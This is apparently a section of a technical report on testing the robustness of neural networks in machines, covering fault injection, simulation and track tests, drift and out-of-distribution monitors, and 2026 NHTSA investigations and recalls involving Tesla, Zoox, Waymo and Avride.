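TR 5469 states that the "vulnerability of deep neural networks to soft errors is low", citing earlier studies. It suggests injecting faults into individual weights to simulate hardware faults, measuring what fraction of failures lead to safe behaviour, and identifying the vulnerable parts of the network. It also states that reliable hardware is as important for AI as for other software, and refers to IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 for lists of fault models.

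The claim is reasonable for an average bit, since most flips in the small network are harmless, but it is much less useful for a product, because a large network has many bits. Suppose a network takes up 2.4 megabytes, like the one that compressed the ACAS Xu table, and its memory has 1,000 flips per megabit in a billion hours, or about 19,200 flips in total. If 1 per cent of them cause a dangerous mistake, there will be 192 dangerous failures in a billion hours, while the strictest level of IEC 61508 allows fewer than ten.

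The Neural Compute Stick results suggest that flipping single weights is a poor substitute for testing the full range of faults that can occur in a chip. They do not directly contradict TR 5469, because a pulse can disturb much more than one bit. An engineer should not rely on the word "low" without figures for the actual network and device.

Manufacturers can reduce the risk in several ways. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits before the network uses them, but it does not protect the logic. A watchdog timer restarts a device that stops responding, which addresses the failures in the last column of the table. TR 5469 also mentions repeating a computation and taking a vote on the results. Repeating it on one chip catches a brief disturbance, but after a lasting collapse that chip would probably give the same wrong answer each time, so the computations should run on separate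 devices.

Kučerák and colleagues recommend detecting a collapse by regularly running the network on a reference image with a known answer. In the collapses where 23 per cent of labels survived, a check with one image would miss nearly a quarter of cases, but a check with three would miss only about 1 per cent if their results were independent. Reloading the network restored its accuracy every time. The interval between checks still matters, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 139 metres between checks ten seconds apart.

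Whether that is acceptable depends on what the machine does in the meantime. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other machines controlled by AI, proposes judging recovery by how often a machine's fallback routine succeeds after an injected fault and how long it takes. Measuring this requires the brakes, sensors and backup software as well as the chip.

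## Tests of the finished system as a whole

In a system-level test, engineers run the network with the machine's sensors, brakes and other software, and check how the machine behaves. For the small network, they check whether a cart carrying it stops before hitting a wall, rather than whether y exceeds 0.3. The cart can stop in time despite many wrong outputs, or crash even though the network performed exactly as it did in the laboratory.

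### Field trials, later judgement and benchmarks

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 divides empirical methods into field trials, a posteriori testing and benchmarking. It presents them as a complement to statistics and proof, for cases where those are insufficient or not viable.

A field trial tests a new system in the situations it is meant for, possibly with a restricted group of users. According to a note in the report, a "situation" includes how people use the system as well as its surroundings. The Russian national edition, ГОСТ Р's *Информационные технологии (ИТ). Интеллект искусственный. Оценка робастности нейронных сетей* (2022), reprints the report's bibliography, which lists trials of a robot at a railway station, automated border gates at Stansted airport and six programs that advised Irish wheat growers when to spray.

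Beede, Elliott and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed staff at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a neural network to detect diabetic eye disease. Nurses often took the photographs in poorly lit rooms, and the system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as unsuitable. A test on stored, good-quality photographs would not have revealed how much the way people worked affected the system.

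Here, "a posteriori testing" means judging outputs after a system has produced them, and the system is the complete machine. The term could also mean testing after the product is finished, but the first meaning fits the bibliography better, though a list of references is not enough to settle the definition. Between the works on field trials and those on benchmarking, the bibliography lists three on machine translation and human judgement, and *DeepTest* (2018). A sentence has many good translations, so an evaluator has to read the output before deciding whether it is acceptable. *DeepTest* ran steering networks on altered images without a car, so it did not test a finished product.

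Testers often have to judge results afterwards. Guerriero, Lyu and Pietrantuono point out that the correct labels for field data are generally unknown, and that labelling by hand is still the most reliable way to obtain them. A technical report on testing AI-based systems, ISO/IEC (2020), also describes how hard it is to determine the expected result, and therefore whether a test has passed, which software engineers call the oracle problem.

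*DeepTest* avoided part of the problem by comparing outputs with each other. Fog or blur does not change where the road goes, so the steering angle should stay nearly the same. An engineer could test the cart this way by driving it towards the wall in bright light and again in dim light, and requiring the two stopping points to be within half a metre of each other. The engineer does not need to know the ideal stopping point, but a cart that hits the wall both times would pass, so at least one absolute requirement is still needed.

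Benchmarking gives several systems the same task and compares their results. In *Artificial intelligence evaluation*, Avrin, who heads AI evaluation at the French national metrology laboratory, recommends benchmarking along with repeatable measurements and test environments that represent real operating conditions.

The ranking of two systems can depend on the measure used. Suppose that over ten runs, cart A stops 2 metres before the wall on average but hits it once, while cart B always stops 1 metre before it. Cart A ranks higher on average distance from the wall, even though it is the only one that collided. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), listed in the bibliography of TR 24029-1, warn that rankings in biomedical image competitions often depend on the test data and the ranking rule. For a safety-critical machine, an absolute limit on collisions is more useful than a high ranking.

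### From a missed reading to a collision

The small network can illustrate how a network's errors cause errors in the machine it controls. Suppose its cart approaches a wall at 5 metres a second and takes ten pairs of readings a second, or one pair every half metre. At 10 metres from the wall, the typical readings are again (0.5, 0.3), and both rise by 0.05 for every metre the cart moves closer. Each reading is subject to uniform noise of up to 0.16. The cart brakes as soon as the network reports an obstacle.

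At 10 metres, the network misses the wall 3.125 per cent of the time, as the statistical assessment found. To find out whether this matters, the engineer needs the stopping distance. If the system takes 0.5 seconds to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second, the distance is

5 · 0.5 + 5² / (2 · 2) = 8.75 metres

The last reading that can prevent a collision is therefore the one at 9 metres. At 9.5 metres, the typical value of x2 is already 0.325, and the noise cannot lower it to 0.15, where the network would miss the wall, so every approach ends safely even though the network alone fails 3 per cent of the time at 10 metres.

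Now suppose dirt lowers the second reading by 0.1. The network misses the wall on 34 per cent of readings at 10 metres and on 18.75 per cent at 9 metres. If the noise changes independently with every reading, the cart crashes only when the network misses the wall on every reading from 14 metres inwards. Multiplying the probabilities of these misses gives a 0.07 per cent chance of a crash. If the error stays the same during each approach, as it might with a sensor that drifts slowly, a cart that misses the wall at 9 metres has also missed it at every earlier reading, so it crashes on 18.75 per cent of approaches.

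| Condition | Readings missed at 10 metres | Crashes, new noise at each reading | Crashes, same error throughout an approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sensors, dry floor | 3.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Dirty second sensor, dry floor | 34.4% | 0.07% | 18.75% |
| Clean sensors, wet floor | 3.1% | 0.08% | 18.75% |

The last two columns differ by a factor of more than 200, although the network gets the same share of individual readings wrong in both cases. Shuffling the readings removes the order of the errors, so a shuffled data set cannot be used to distinguish the two cases.

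On the wet floor, the cart slows by only 1.5 metres per second every second, so its stopping distance grows to about 10.8 metres. The network must therefore report the wall while the cart is at least 11 metres away, instead of 9. Tests of the network alone could not reveal this danger, because the wet floor does not change the network's inputs or outputs.

A second type of sensor can catch some of the remaining errors. If an ultrasonic sensor fails to detect 5 per cent of walls, independently of the network, the crash rate falls from 18.75 per cent to 0.9 per cent. If both tend to fail on the same walls, the crash rate could be as high as 5 per cent, and testing the network and the sensor separately cannot show which figure is right.

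Manufacturers also add software that limits what the network can make the machine do. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 describes supervision functions that keep a system's behaviour within safe limits, mechanisms that detect when to switch to another component, and redundancy. These measures all operate outside the network, so a model-level test doesn't measure their benefits or reveal their faults, such as a supervision function that brakes for shadows.

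### When small errors grow

Feedback can make errors worse when a car steers by camera, because each steering command affects the next image the network receives. Engineers can test the network open-loop, by running it on stored images without using its output to steer, or closed-loop, by letting the output steer the car or a simulation of it.

Three hypothetical networks each keep a car in its lane at 20 metres a second. Each takes the car's position s, measured in metres to the right of the lane's centre, and chooses a heading in degrees, where 0 is straight along the lane and positive values point right. The engineers have recordings from a careful driver who always stayed at s = 0. The car has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, and a heading of 1 degree moves it sideways by about 0.35 metres a second.

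| Network | Heading it chooses | Error on the recordings | What happens on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − 5s | 1 degree | Settles 0.2 metres right of centre |
| B | 1 | 1 degree | Leaves the lane after 2.6 seconds |
| C | s | 0 | Goes straight until a gust pushes it aside, then leaves the lane |

A and B look identical on the recordings, but only A corrects itself when it drifts. C has a perfect score on the recordings, but it steers away from the centre of the lane whenever the car is off it. If wind pushes the car 0.1 metres to one side while C is steering, the distance doubles about every two seconds, and the car leaves its lane after 6.3 seconds. Of the three, only A should be used in a car, even though C scores highest on the recordings.

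Real recordings contain some off-centre images, and developers can create more by shifting the camera view. These images make the recordings more like what the car would encounter with the network driving, but differences remain. The network's mistakes determine which situations the car gets into, and those may differ from anything a human driver would produce.

Haq, Shin and colleagues (2020) studied this difference in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. They ran steering networks on stored images and measured the error in the steering angle, then let the networks drive a simulated car and measured how far it strayed from the centre of its lane. Large errors on the stored images always corresponded to serious departures in the simulator, but many departures occurred without a large error on the stored images. A 2021 follow-up study found no practically useful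 conditions under which testing on stored images could replace testing in the simulator.

*Model vs System Level Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) replicated the work, extended it to a small radio-controlled car, and reached a milder conclusion. It found that errors on individual images agreed with failures on the road, provided the comparison used accurate labels, similar-looking images and the stretch just before the car failed.

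The two results can be reconciled. An engineer who knows where the car failed can find the bad outputs that led up to the failure, but someone who has only a stored data set does not know which stretch to examine, and an average over the whole drive can hide a few bad seconds. In a ten-minute drive, three seconds of errors ten times the usual size would raise the average error by only 4.5 per cent. The replication suggests that model-level tests could predict failures much better if engineers scored them differently, for example by looking for runs of errors in the same direction, but it does not justify the usual practice of reporting one average.

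Both studies concern networks that steer directly from camera images, so each output strongly affects the next input. A network that only recognises signs has less influence on its next input, but the rest of the car can still greatly change the outcome, as the sticker attacks on commercial cars showed.

### Four stages from computer to field

Engineers usually replace simulated parts with real ones gradually. TR 5469 has separate clauses on system-level, virtual and physical testing, and the usual stages run from fully virtual to fully physical:

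| Stage | What is real | What the engineer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The trained network and usually the control software | Everything, including the weather and the exact noise |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The control computer and its final program | The simulated surroundings and the signals sent to the computer |
| Test track | The whole machine, the ground and the weather | The scenario, the obstacles and who is present |
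| Limited field trial | The machine, its users and its surroundings | The route, the hours, the speed and the supervision |

**Simulation** is the only stage at which the engineer can repeat the cart's approach to the wall exactly and change one thing at a time. A program can run 100,000 approaches with any combination of dirt, water and noise. With a dirty sensor on a dry floor, it counts about 70 crashes. That figure assumes that the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the last. If the real error persists from one reading to the next, the simulation underestimates the crash rate by a factor of more than 200, and more runs do not correct this.

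**Hardware-in-the-loop** testing connects the actual control computer to a simulator on a bench. The simulator calculates the cart's position, sends matching sensor signals to the computer, receives its brake command and moves the simulated cart accordingly. The computer runs its final program at its real speed, so the test reveals timing errors. If the reaction takes 0.9 seconds instead of the 0.5 assumed in simulation, for example, the stopping distance grows to 10.75 metres, and the crash rates on a dry floor with clean sensors match those on the wet floor.

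The bench is also a good place to inject hardware faults, because a simulated crash damages nothing. But the simulator has to keep pace with the real computer, so 10,000 approaches of 4 seconds each take about 11 hours on one bench. For camera systems, feeding images straight into the computer bypasses the lens and the image sensor. Pointing the real camera at a screen includes them but limits the brightness to what the screen can produce. Low sun, which causes problems for many cameras, is hard to reproduce either way.

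On a **test track**, engineers run the machine with its real brakes, tyres and sensors, using soft obstacles instead of people. They can wet the floor and choose the speed, but they can't repeat a run exactly, and they get far fewer runs. If a cart completes 20 approaches without a crash, the engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that it crashes on fewer than 14 per cent of approaches.

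Twenty runs on the track would include at least one crash 98 per cent of the time with a wet floor and an error that lasts for a whole approach, but only about 1.5 per cent of the time with new noise at each reading. Track tests are therefore useful for exposing wrong assumptions, which tend to have large effects, but poor for measuring rare failures.

A **limited field trial** exposes the system to people and objects that nobody thought to simulate. The cart might work in one warehouse aisle, by day and at half speed, with an employee holding a stop button. Someone may hang a jacket over a sensor, or leave a pallet wrapped in shiny film where the plan shows empty floor. The British government's 2015 code of practice for testing driverless cars, another work in the bibliography of TR 24029-1, similarly calls for a trained driver or operator to supervise the vehicle and be ready to take over.

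Supervision protects the public but makes the test results harder to interpret. If the employee presses the button 10 metres from a wall, nobody knows whether the cart would have stopped by itself. Counting every press as a failure exaggerates the danger, but ignoring every press could hide cases in which the cart would have crashed. Engineers can replay the recorded situation in a simulator to see what the cart would have done without the press, although the result then depends on the simulator. Staff may also behave more carefully around a cart that they know is being tested.

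### How far can engineers trust the simulator?

Most system-level evidence comes from simulation because it is cheap and safe. However, a simulator can produce errors in sensor readings, the machine's movement and the duration of each step.

TR 5469 notes that developers often use AI for phenomena so complex that no scientific model of them exists. Simulators are therefore likely to be least accurate in the situations where their results matter most. Engineers have good equations for a braking cart, which is one reason they rarely need a neural network to work out its stopping distance. They have no equations as good for spray on a camera lens or a crowd leaving a stadium, where they need the network most.

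*Mind the Gap!* (2022), also by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, compared simulated and physical tests of a small self-driving model car. The team built a digital twin, a simulation of the same car on the same track, and ran corresponding tests in both, including tests with accidentally corrupted inputs and adversarial ones. Although the simulation was a close copy, its results differed from the physical ones in important ways. Some outcomes still carried over, and for others the network's uncertainty in the simulator helped predict what the physical car would do, so engineers could skip some physical tests.

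A model car on an indoor track is much simpler to simulate than a full-sized car in traffic, because there is no rain, no other drivers and no suspension that needs modelling. If a careful simulation of the track still gives different results from the real one, there is at least as much reason to doubt a simulation of a city. But carmakers can spend far more on their simulators than a university team, so the gap between simulation and reality may not be the same size for them.

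Comparing simulators with each other is cheaper than building a test track. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing* (2025), Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco searched for failures of lane-keeping systems with more than one simulator and prioritized scenarios in which the simulators agreed. This found a higher share of failures that were not peculiar to one simulator. Agreement makes it less likely that a failure comes from a quirk of one simulator, but it does not protect against a mistake that all the simulators share, such as modelling lenses as perfectly clean.

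The most direct check of a simulator is to run the same scenarios in it and on the track, but the overall rate of agreement can mislead when most scenarios don't end in a crash. Suppose the simulator predicts crashes in 10 of 100 scenarios. On the track, 6 of these 10 lead to a crash, as do 4 of the other 90. Simulator and track agree in 92 per cent of scenarios, yet the simulator missed 4 of the 10 real crashes. A simulator that never predicted a crash would still agree with the track in 90 per cent of scenarios.

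If the simulator misses a real crash, the fault may reach customers, whereas a crash that occurs only in the simulator wastes an afternoon on the track. A report on a simulator should therefore give the share of real failures that the simulator predicted as well as the overall agreement. TR 24029-1 lists the choice between real and synthetic data among the issues that can affect robustness. Mentioning this in a test protocol is not enough, and the developer should justify each important part of the simulation with measurements from the real machine.

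### Should the whole machine be the main test?

The best argument for testing the whole machine is that it measures harm directly, which avoids the unsolved problem of converting a perturbation radius or a drop in accuracy into an accident rate. It can also reveal problems that don't belong to any single component, such as the danger from the wet floor.

Critics rightly object that the machine will meet far more situations than anyone can stage. This is clearly true for the most critical functions, where a strong reliability claim would require an impractical number of hours of driving. Engineers can reduce the problem by focusing track tests on weaknesses found through attacks, proofs and corrupted images. For the cart, the proof that a low x2 is dangerous suggests testing with a dirty second sensor before testing with a dirty first one. Scenarios chosen this way are good for finding failures,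 but their failure rate doesn't represent the rate in ordinary use.

The objection that these tests are hard to repeat is easier to answer. A team can remove much of the subjective judgement by replacing "the cart stopped in good time" with "the cart stopped at least 0.5 metres before the wall", measured by an instrument. Wind, temperature and people will still vary, but part of the test's purpose is to see how the machine copes with that variation, because a machine that passes only under identical conditions is not robust. It therefore makes sense to run each scenario several times and report the spread of the results.

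Finding a problem late can be expensive. If track tests show that the cart needs a better sensor, the company may already have ordered thousands of the old one. Starting with simulation and a hardware bench catches many problems earlier, but not those that depend on something missing from the simulator, which are often the ones nobody expected.

A crash alone is hard to diagnose because the cause might be the sensor, the network, the delay or the brakes. Good logs largely solve this problem. If the log records y rising above 0.3 at 11 metres and the cart still hit the wall, the engineer can rule out a missed reading and look at the delay and the brakes. The engineer can then replay the recorded readings to the network alone. Logs help less in a car with several networks that exchange information, because the logs are much larger and the cause may be an interaction between networks.

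A less familiar objection seems more serious than any of these: a whole-system test can pass because one part compensates for another, which hides how little margin is left. The clean cart never crashes on the dry floor, so its system-level result is perfect, but the model-level test shows that the network misses 3 per cent of readings at 10 metres. If the customer later loads the cart so heavily that it needs 11 metres to stop, those misses begin to matter, and the system-level result would not have revealed this risk. Engineers who measure only crashes should at least record how close each run came to one. Here, the distance at which the network first reported the wall would have shown the shrinking margin.

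Whole-system testing is therefore convincing as a check on the assumptions behind all the other results, but much less so as a replacement for them. No proof about the small network could have included the water on the floor. However, a faultless series of runs applies only to one combination of network, computer, brakes, load and surroundings, and the manufacturer has to work out which tests to repeat whenever one of these changes.

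## Evidence from systems in use

Even if the manufacturer changes nothing after release, a machine's lenses get dirty, its sensors age, and customers use it in places where nobody tested it. Records from use show how well the machine works under these conditions, but collecting them requires running it where its errors can hurt people. Manufacturers therefore also install software meant to detect problems before they cause harm.

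### Repeating the tests on fresh data

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 includes regular field tests to check that the system's domain of use is still compatible with the domain in which the developer validated it. The tests keep the original thresholds, which matters because performance can decline gradually. A network that loses 0.2 percentage points of accuracy a month will have lost 4.8 points after two years, but engineers who compare each month only with the one before will never see an alarming drop.

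New data rarely come with correct answers. For the cart in the previous section, the answers arrive a few seconds late, when the cart has stopped and someone can measure how far away the wall was. A car company usually has to pay people to label its images, so it can check only a small sample.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a monthly test has a 5 per cent chance of failing a network that is still good enough, 12 tests have a 46 per cent chance of failing it at least once. Engineers can guard against this by repeating a failed test on a new sample, provided the machine operates under restrictions in the meantime.

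Drift detection needs no correct answers, because it only compares recent inputs with older ones. One common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

F(x) is the share of readings at or below x. With clean sensors, the cart's second reading at 10 metres from the wall lies between 0.14 and 0.46. Dirt that lowers this reading by 0.1 gives D = 0.1/0.32, or about 0.31. If the engineer has plenty of old readings, about 20 new ones are enough to make a gap of that size statistically significant.

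With a million new readings, a shift of only 0.0004 would be statistically significant too, although it would hardly affect how often the network fails. The alarm should therefore depend on the size of the shift as well as its significance. Even a large shift is only a reason to test the network again, and some dangerous changes cause no shift, as when the wet floor lengthened the cart's stopping distance without changing any readings.

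### A detector for the dirty sensor

A runtime monitor is software that checks a network's inputs or outputs during operation and can warn a driver, slow the machine or switch to a backup. One type, the out-of-distribution detector, flags inputs unlike those the developer built the network to handle. The draft standard's example is Austrian German spoken to a speech recogniser designed for the German of Germany.

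In the cart example, x1 is typically 0.2 higher than x2 at every distance. A simple detector can therefore raise an alarm when

|x1 − x2 − 0.2| > τ

where τ is a threshold that the engineer chooses. Dirt on the second sensor raises the difference to 0.3. But noise can change each reading by up to 0.16, and therefore the difference by up to 0.32, so one pair of readings reveals little. The detector can instead average the difference over 100 pairs. If each approach to a wall provides ten usable pairs, this takes ten approaches.

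| What the detector uses | τ | False alarms with clean sensors | Dirty sensor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of readings | 0.24 | 6.3% | 84% |
| Average of 100 pairs, new noise at each reading | 0.05 | About 1 in 8,000 | About 1 in 16,000 |
| Average of 100 pairs, same error throughout an approach | 0.05 | 23% | 11% |

Averaging works very well if the noise changes with every reading. If the error lasts for a whole approach, the 100 pairs contain only ten independent errors, and the same detector becomes unreliable. It would also detect the problem too late, because a cart with a dirty sensor and lasting errors crashes on 18.75 per cent of approaches and so has an 87 per cent chance of at least one crash in ten approaches.

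A higher τ reduces false alarms but leaves more dirt undetected. False alarms also have consequences. In the Thai clinics, patients got no result when the eye-disease system rejected their photograph.

The detector also misses faults that lower both readings equally. For example, a weak power supply that lowered both by 0.16 would leave their difference at 0.2. The typical readings at 10 metres would then be 0.34 and 0.14, so y would be 0.28, and the network would fail to detect the wall without triggering an alarm. The detector also does not help when the network fails on ordinary inputs, as it does on 3 per cent of readings at 10 metres with clean sensors.

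A detector needs its own robustness assessment. Engineers have to measure its false alarms and missed detections under the same perturbations they use to test the network, and check that each alarm leaves enough time to act. If the detector and the network use the same camera, engineers should also test whether one patch of glare can make both fail.

### Tesla's detector in glare and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating software in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) that is meant to detect when poor visibility degrades the system. FSD is a driver assistance system that steers and brakes while a human supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone, and added the detection software. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the suspected defect is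 that this software does not detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crash reports. In March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this sort. NHTSA reports that in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the warning was missing or late when the driver most needed it.

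A late warning can be nearly as bad as none. A driver who takes two seconds to react at 100 kilometres an hour travels 56 metres before braking, so the driver needs a warning at least 56 metres plus the braking distance ahead of the hazard.

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on a fatal crash in November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also has concerns about the updated version and is examining six more recent incidents.

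Tests before release could probably have exposed this weakness. Glare, fog and dust are ordinary conditions, and engineers can reproduce them on a track and time the alert. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for such measurements, including the delay between the first sign of an obscured view and the alert, and the greatest distance at which the system detects objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for validation records from before and after the switch to cameras alone, and for material related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Until Tesla's answers are public, outsiders cannot tell whether it skipped such tests or ran them and accepted the results.

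In August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of the questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). No recall appears to have followed by early December 2026.

The record on needless braking is less serious. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a 2022 inquiry into 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). This is some reason to prefer a more sensitive detector, although drivers who receive many false warnings may learn to ignore them.

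### Robotaxi recalls in 2026

American manufacturers also file recall reports for defects that they correct with a software update. These reports describe what the machine did, but the field for the technical cause is often blank.

The clearest failure of perception is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which the robotaxi company Zoox filed in July. On 20 June, an empty Zoox vehicle encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene with no cones around it. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Zoox concluded that its software might not detect heavy smoke, and recalled all 105 vehicles that used the software. The company found no similar events, and released new software on 15 July.

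Engineers could have found this weakness with artificial smoke on a test track, but only if someone had thought to include smoke in the domain of use. A single incident revealed this omission, which no amount of testing within that domain would have done.

In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis although their perception had apparently worked. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, but kept going. The car would have passed a test of its water detector alone, but a closed-loop simulation could have revealed the danger. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the domain of use, with weather controls and map changes that kept the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

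Waymo's next recall, in June, covered 3,871 cars that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, where cars did not recognise signs for closed ramps, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Tests with staged closures might have found either fault, but temporary road layouts vary so much that passing such tests would not have ruled out other faults.

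Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars that run the same software tend to fail in the same way in the same place, so these 13 events may amount to only two or three independent failures. Counting them as 13 independent failures in a reliability calculation would understate the uncertainty in the failure rate.

Avride, which tests self-driving cars with a human operator on board, corrected a software defect before recognising it. NHTSA opened an inquiry in May 2026 into 21 incidents. After a request for more information, Avride re-examined them along with near misses and cases where the operator had taken over. In August it identified a defect that could make a car swerve or merge into the path of another vehicle, and found that updates released between January and March had already resolved it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*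 (2026) covers 223 vehicles and attributes the defect to inaccurate manoeuvres that the software could carry out "with high confidence". A monitor that relied on the software's own uncertainty would probably have missed them. Simulating traffic in the next lane is a standard test, so earlier tests could plausibly have found at least some of these manoeuvres.

### Did the fix work?

Waymo's experience with school buses shows why a software update needs a new evaluation. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its stop arm out, but Waymo's cars sometimes drove past. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* limits the recall to software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November, which suggests that an update introduced the fault or made it worse.

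Outsiders supplied much of the evidence. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo, cites a letter from the Austin school district that documented 19 violations. Scenes with school buses are common and easy to simulate, so Waymo could have run a fixed set of them before each release.

Waymo said all affected cars had the corrected software by 17 November 2025. Nearly a year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

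The incidents prove that the fix did not end the problem, but they do not prove that it was useless. The faulty software was in use for about 13 weeks before the fix was complete, and the new inquiry began almost 51 weeks later. If the cars drove the same distance every week and the fix halved the rate of violations, about two-thirds of the violations would still have occurred after the fix.

Waymo's remedy for construction zones may also have been incomplete. The company had updated every affected car by 29 June 2026, but in November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes and, in a separate problem, failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

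Developers can replay every past failure whenever they change the software. They should also vary the scenes, because an update may fix the behaviour at one bus stop but not at others.

### Networks that keep learning

A network that continues to learn in use receives a small update with every batch of new data. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires tests on both the old and the new data because the network uses the same weights for both. Adjusting those weights to suit recent inputs can make the network less accurate on inputs that have become rare.

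The earlier pedestrian detector misses one person in 1,000 by day and ten in 1,000 by night, or 1.9 in 1,000 overall when a tenth of its encounters are at night. Suppose it then learns all summer from data in which only 2 per cent of encounters are at night, and its misses fall to 0.5 in 1,000 by day but rise to 30 in 1,000 by night.

On the summer data, the updated detector misses 1.09 people in 1,000, while the original would have missed 1.18. On the old data, the updated detector misses 3.45 in 1,000, compared with 1.9 for the original. If the limit is two in 1,000, a test on new data alone would pass a detector that exceeds that limit when the nights get longer. A test on old data alone cannot show how the network handles conditions missing from that data.

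A formal re-evaluation can also use earlier results to show whether robustness is rising or falling. This requires the operator to record which version of the network produced each result.

### What crash records leave out

The nine Tesla crashes cannot be converted into a crash rate because the distance the cars drove in poor visibility is not public. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would not show how many of those miles were driven in glare or fog.

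Waymo's total mileage is better known. When NHTSA opened its first school bus inquiry, it noted that the cars were covering about two million miles a week and inferred that similar incidents had likely happened before. Total mileage is still only a rough measure of exposure, and the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered would be a better one.

Reporting is uneven as well. Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. A company that records every near miss can therefore look worse than one that records few. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the crashes in federal filings, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them. A report that the system was engaged does not establish that it caused the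 crash.

Software also changes faster than evidence accumulates. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a certain type of crash happens less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet needs to drive about 300 million miles without one. At two million miles a week, that takes nearly three years. The releases covered by the school bus recall spanned 11 weeks, or about 22 million miles at that pace. Driving that distance with no such crashes would show only that they happen less than about once in 7 million miles. Combining mileage across versions gives a larger total, but assumes that no update made the system worse.

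Field records are much better at showing that a rare failure is possible than at showing how often it will happen. Zoox, for example, had one smoke incident. If such incidents occur independently, a single incident is statistically compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 over the same period, a range of more than 200-fold.

### The Industrial AI Robustness Card

Records are inconsistent partly because their formats differ. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for networks that process series of sensor readings in industry. The form has sections for general information, intended use, data, evaluation and limitations, and links them to the articles of the EU's AI Act, which requires monitoring of high-risk systems after sale.

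The card comes with instructions for producing the evidence:

- **Data:** Engineers record missing values and drift, and give each version of the dataset its own identifier. They train on earlier readings and test on later ones, with a gap between them, so that information from the test period cannot leak into the training.
- **Domain of use:** They set an acceptable range for each sensor or estimate how densely the training data cover each region of possible inputs. Readings from sparsely covered regions can then trigger a warning.
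- **Stress tests:** They prefer real examples, such as a particular batch or machine, and simulate sensor faults where real failures are scarce. For simulated faults, they plot performance against severity.
- **Uncertainty:** They check whether the network's stated margins of error are right. If it gives ranges that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of later measurements should fall inside them.

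Windmann and colleagues filled in a card for a network that forecasts the penicillin concentration in a fermentation tank. Such forecasts could reduce the need for slow laboratory tests. Most of the effort went into organising the data and scenarios, and software could then generate the card automatically. Engineers can therefore produce a new card for each version of the network and compare it with the old ones. A factory that still takes occasional laboratory samples could also check the forecasts against them.

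The example used a simulated fermentation process, so it shows the form is workable but not that it catches problems in a real factory. The card also describes only the model, leaving out the integrated hardware and most security questions. Windmann and colleagues state that it is not enough by itself for a high-risk system.

A card for robotaxis would also need fields for the distance driven in each condition, the software version in each incident, and the time between a warning and a crash. NHTSA had to ask Tesla for the last two.

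## How the kinds of evidence compare and combine

A manufacturer can complete a robustness card for every version of its network and still not know what the results add up to. The methods answer different questions and depend on different assumptions:

| Evidence | Question it answers | Strength of the answer | What the engineer must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Does any permitted input cause a failure? | Certain for every input in the stated region | The right region, a correct verifier, and arithmetic that matches the chip |
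| Adversarial testing | Can a search find an input that causes a failure? | Certain if it finds one, weak if it doesn't | A strong enough attack |
| Statistical testing | How often do failures occur? | A limit with a stated confidence | Independent samples from the right distribution |
| Tests on the target chip | Does the installed version match the trained one, and what do hardware faults do to it? | Certain for the inputs and faults tried | Realistic fault models |
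| Tests of the whole machine | Does the machine behave safely? | Direct, but from few runs | Realistic scenarios and simulators |
| Records from use | What goes wrong in service? | Certain that a failure is possible, weak on how often | Complete reporting and known exposure |

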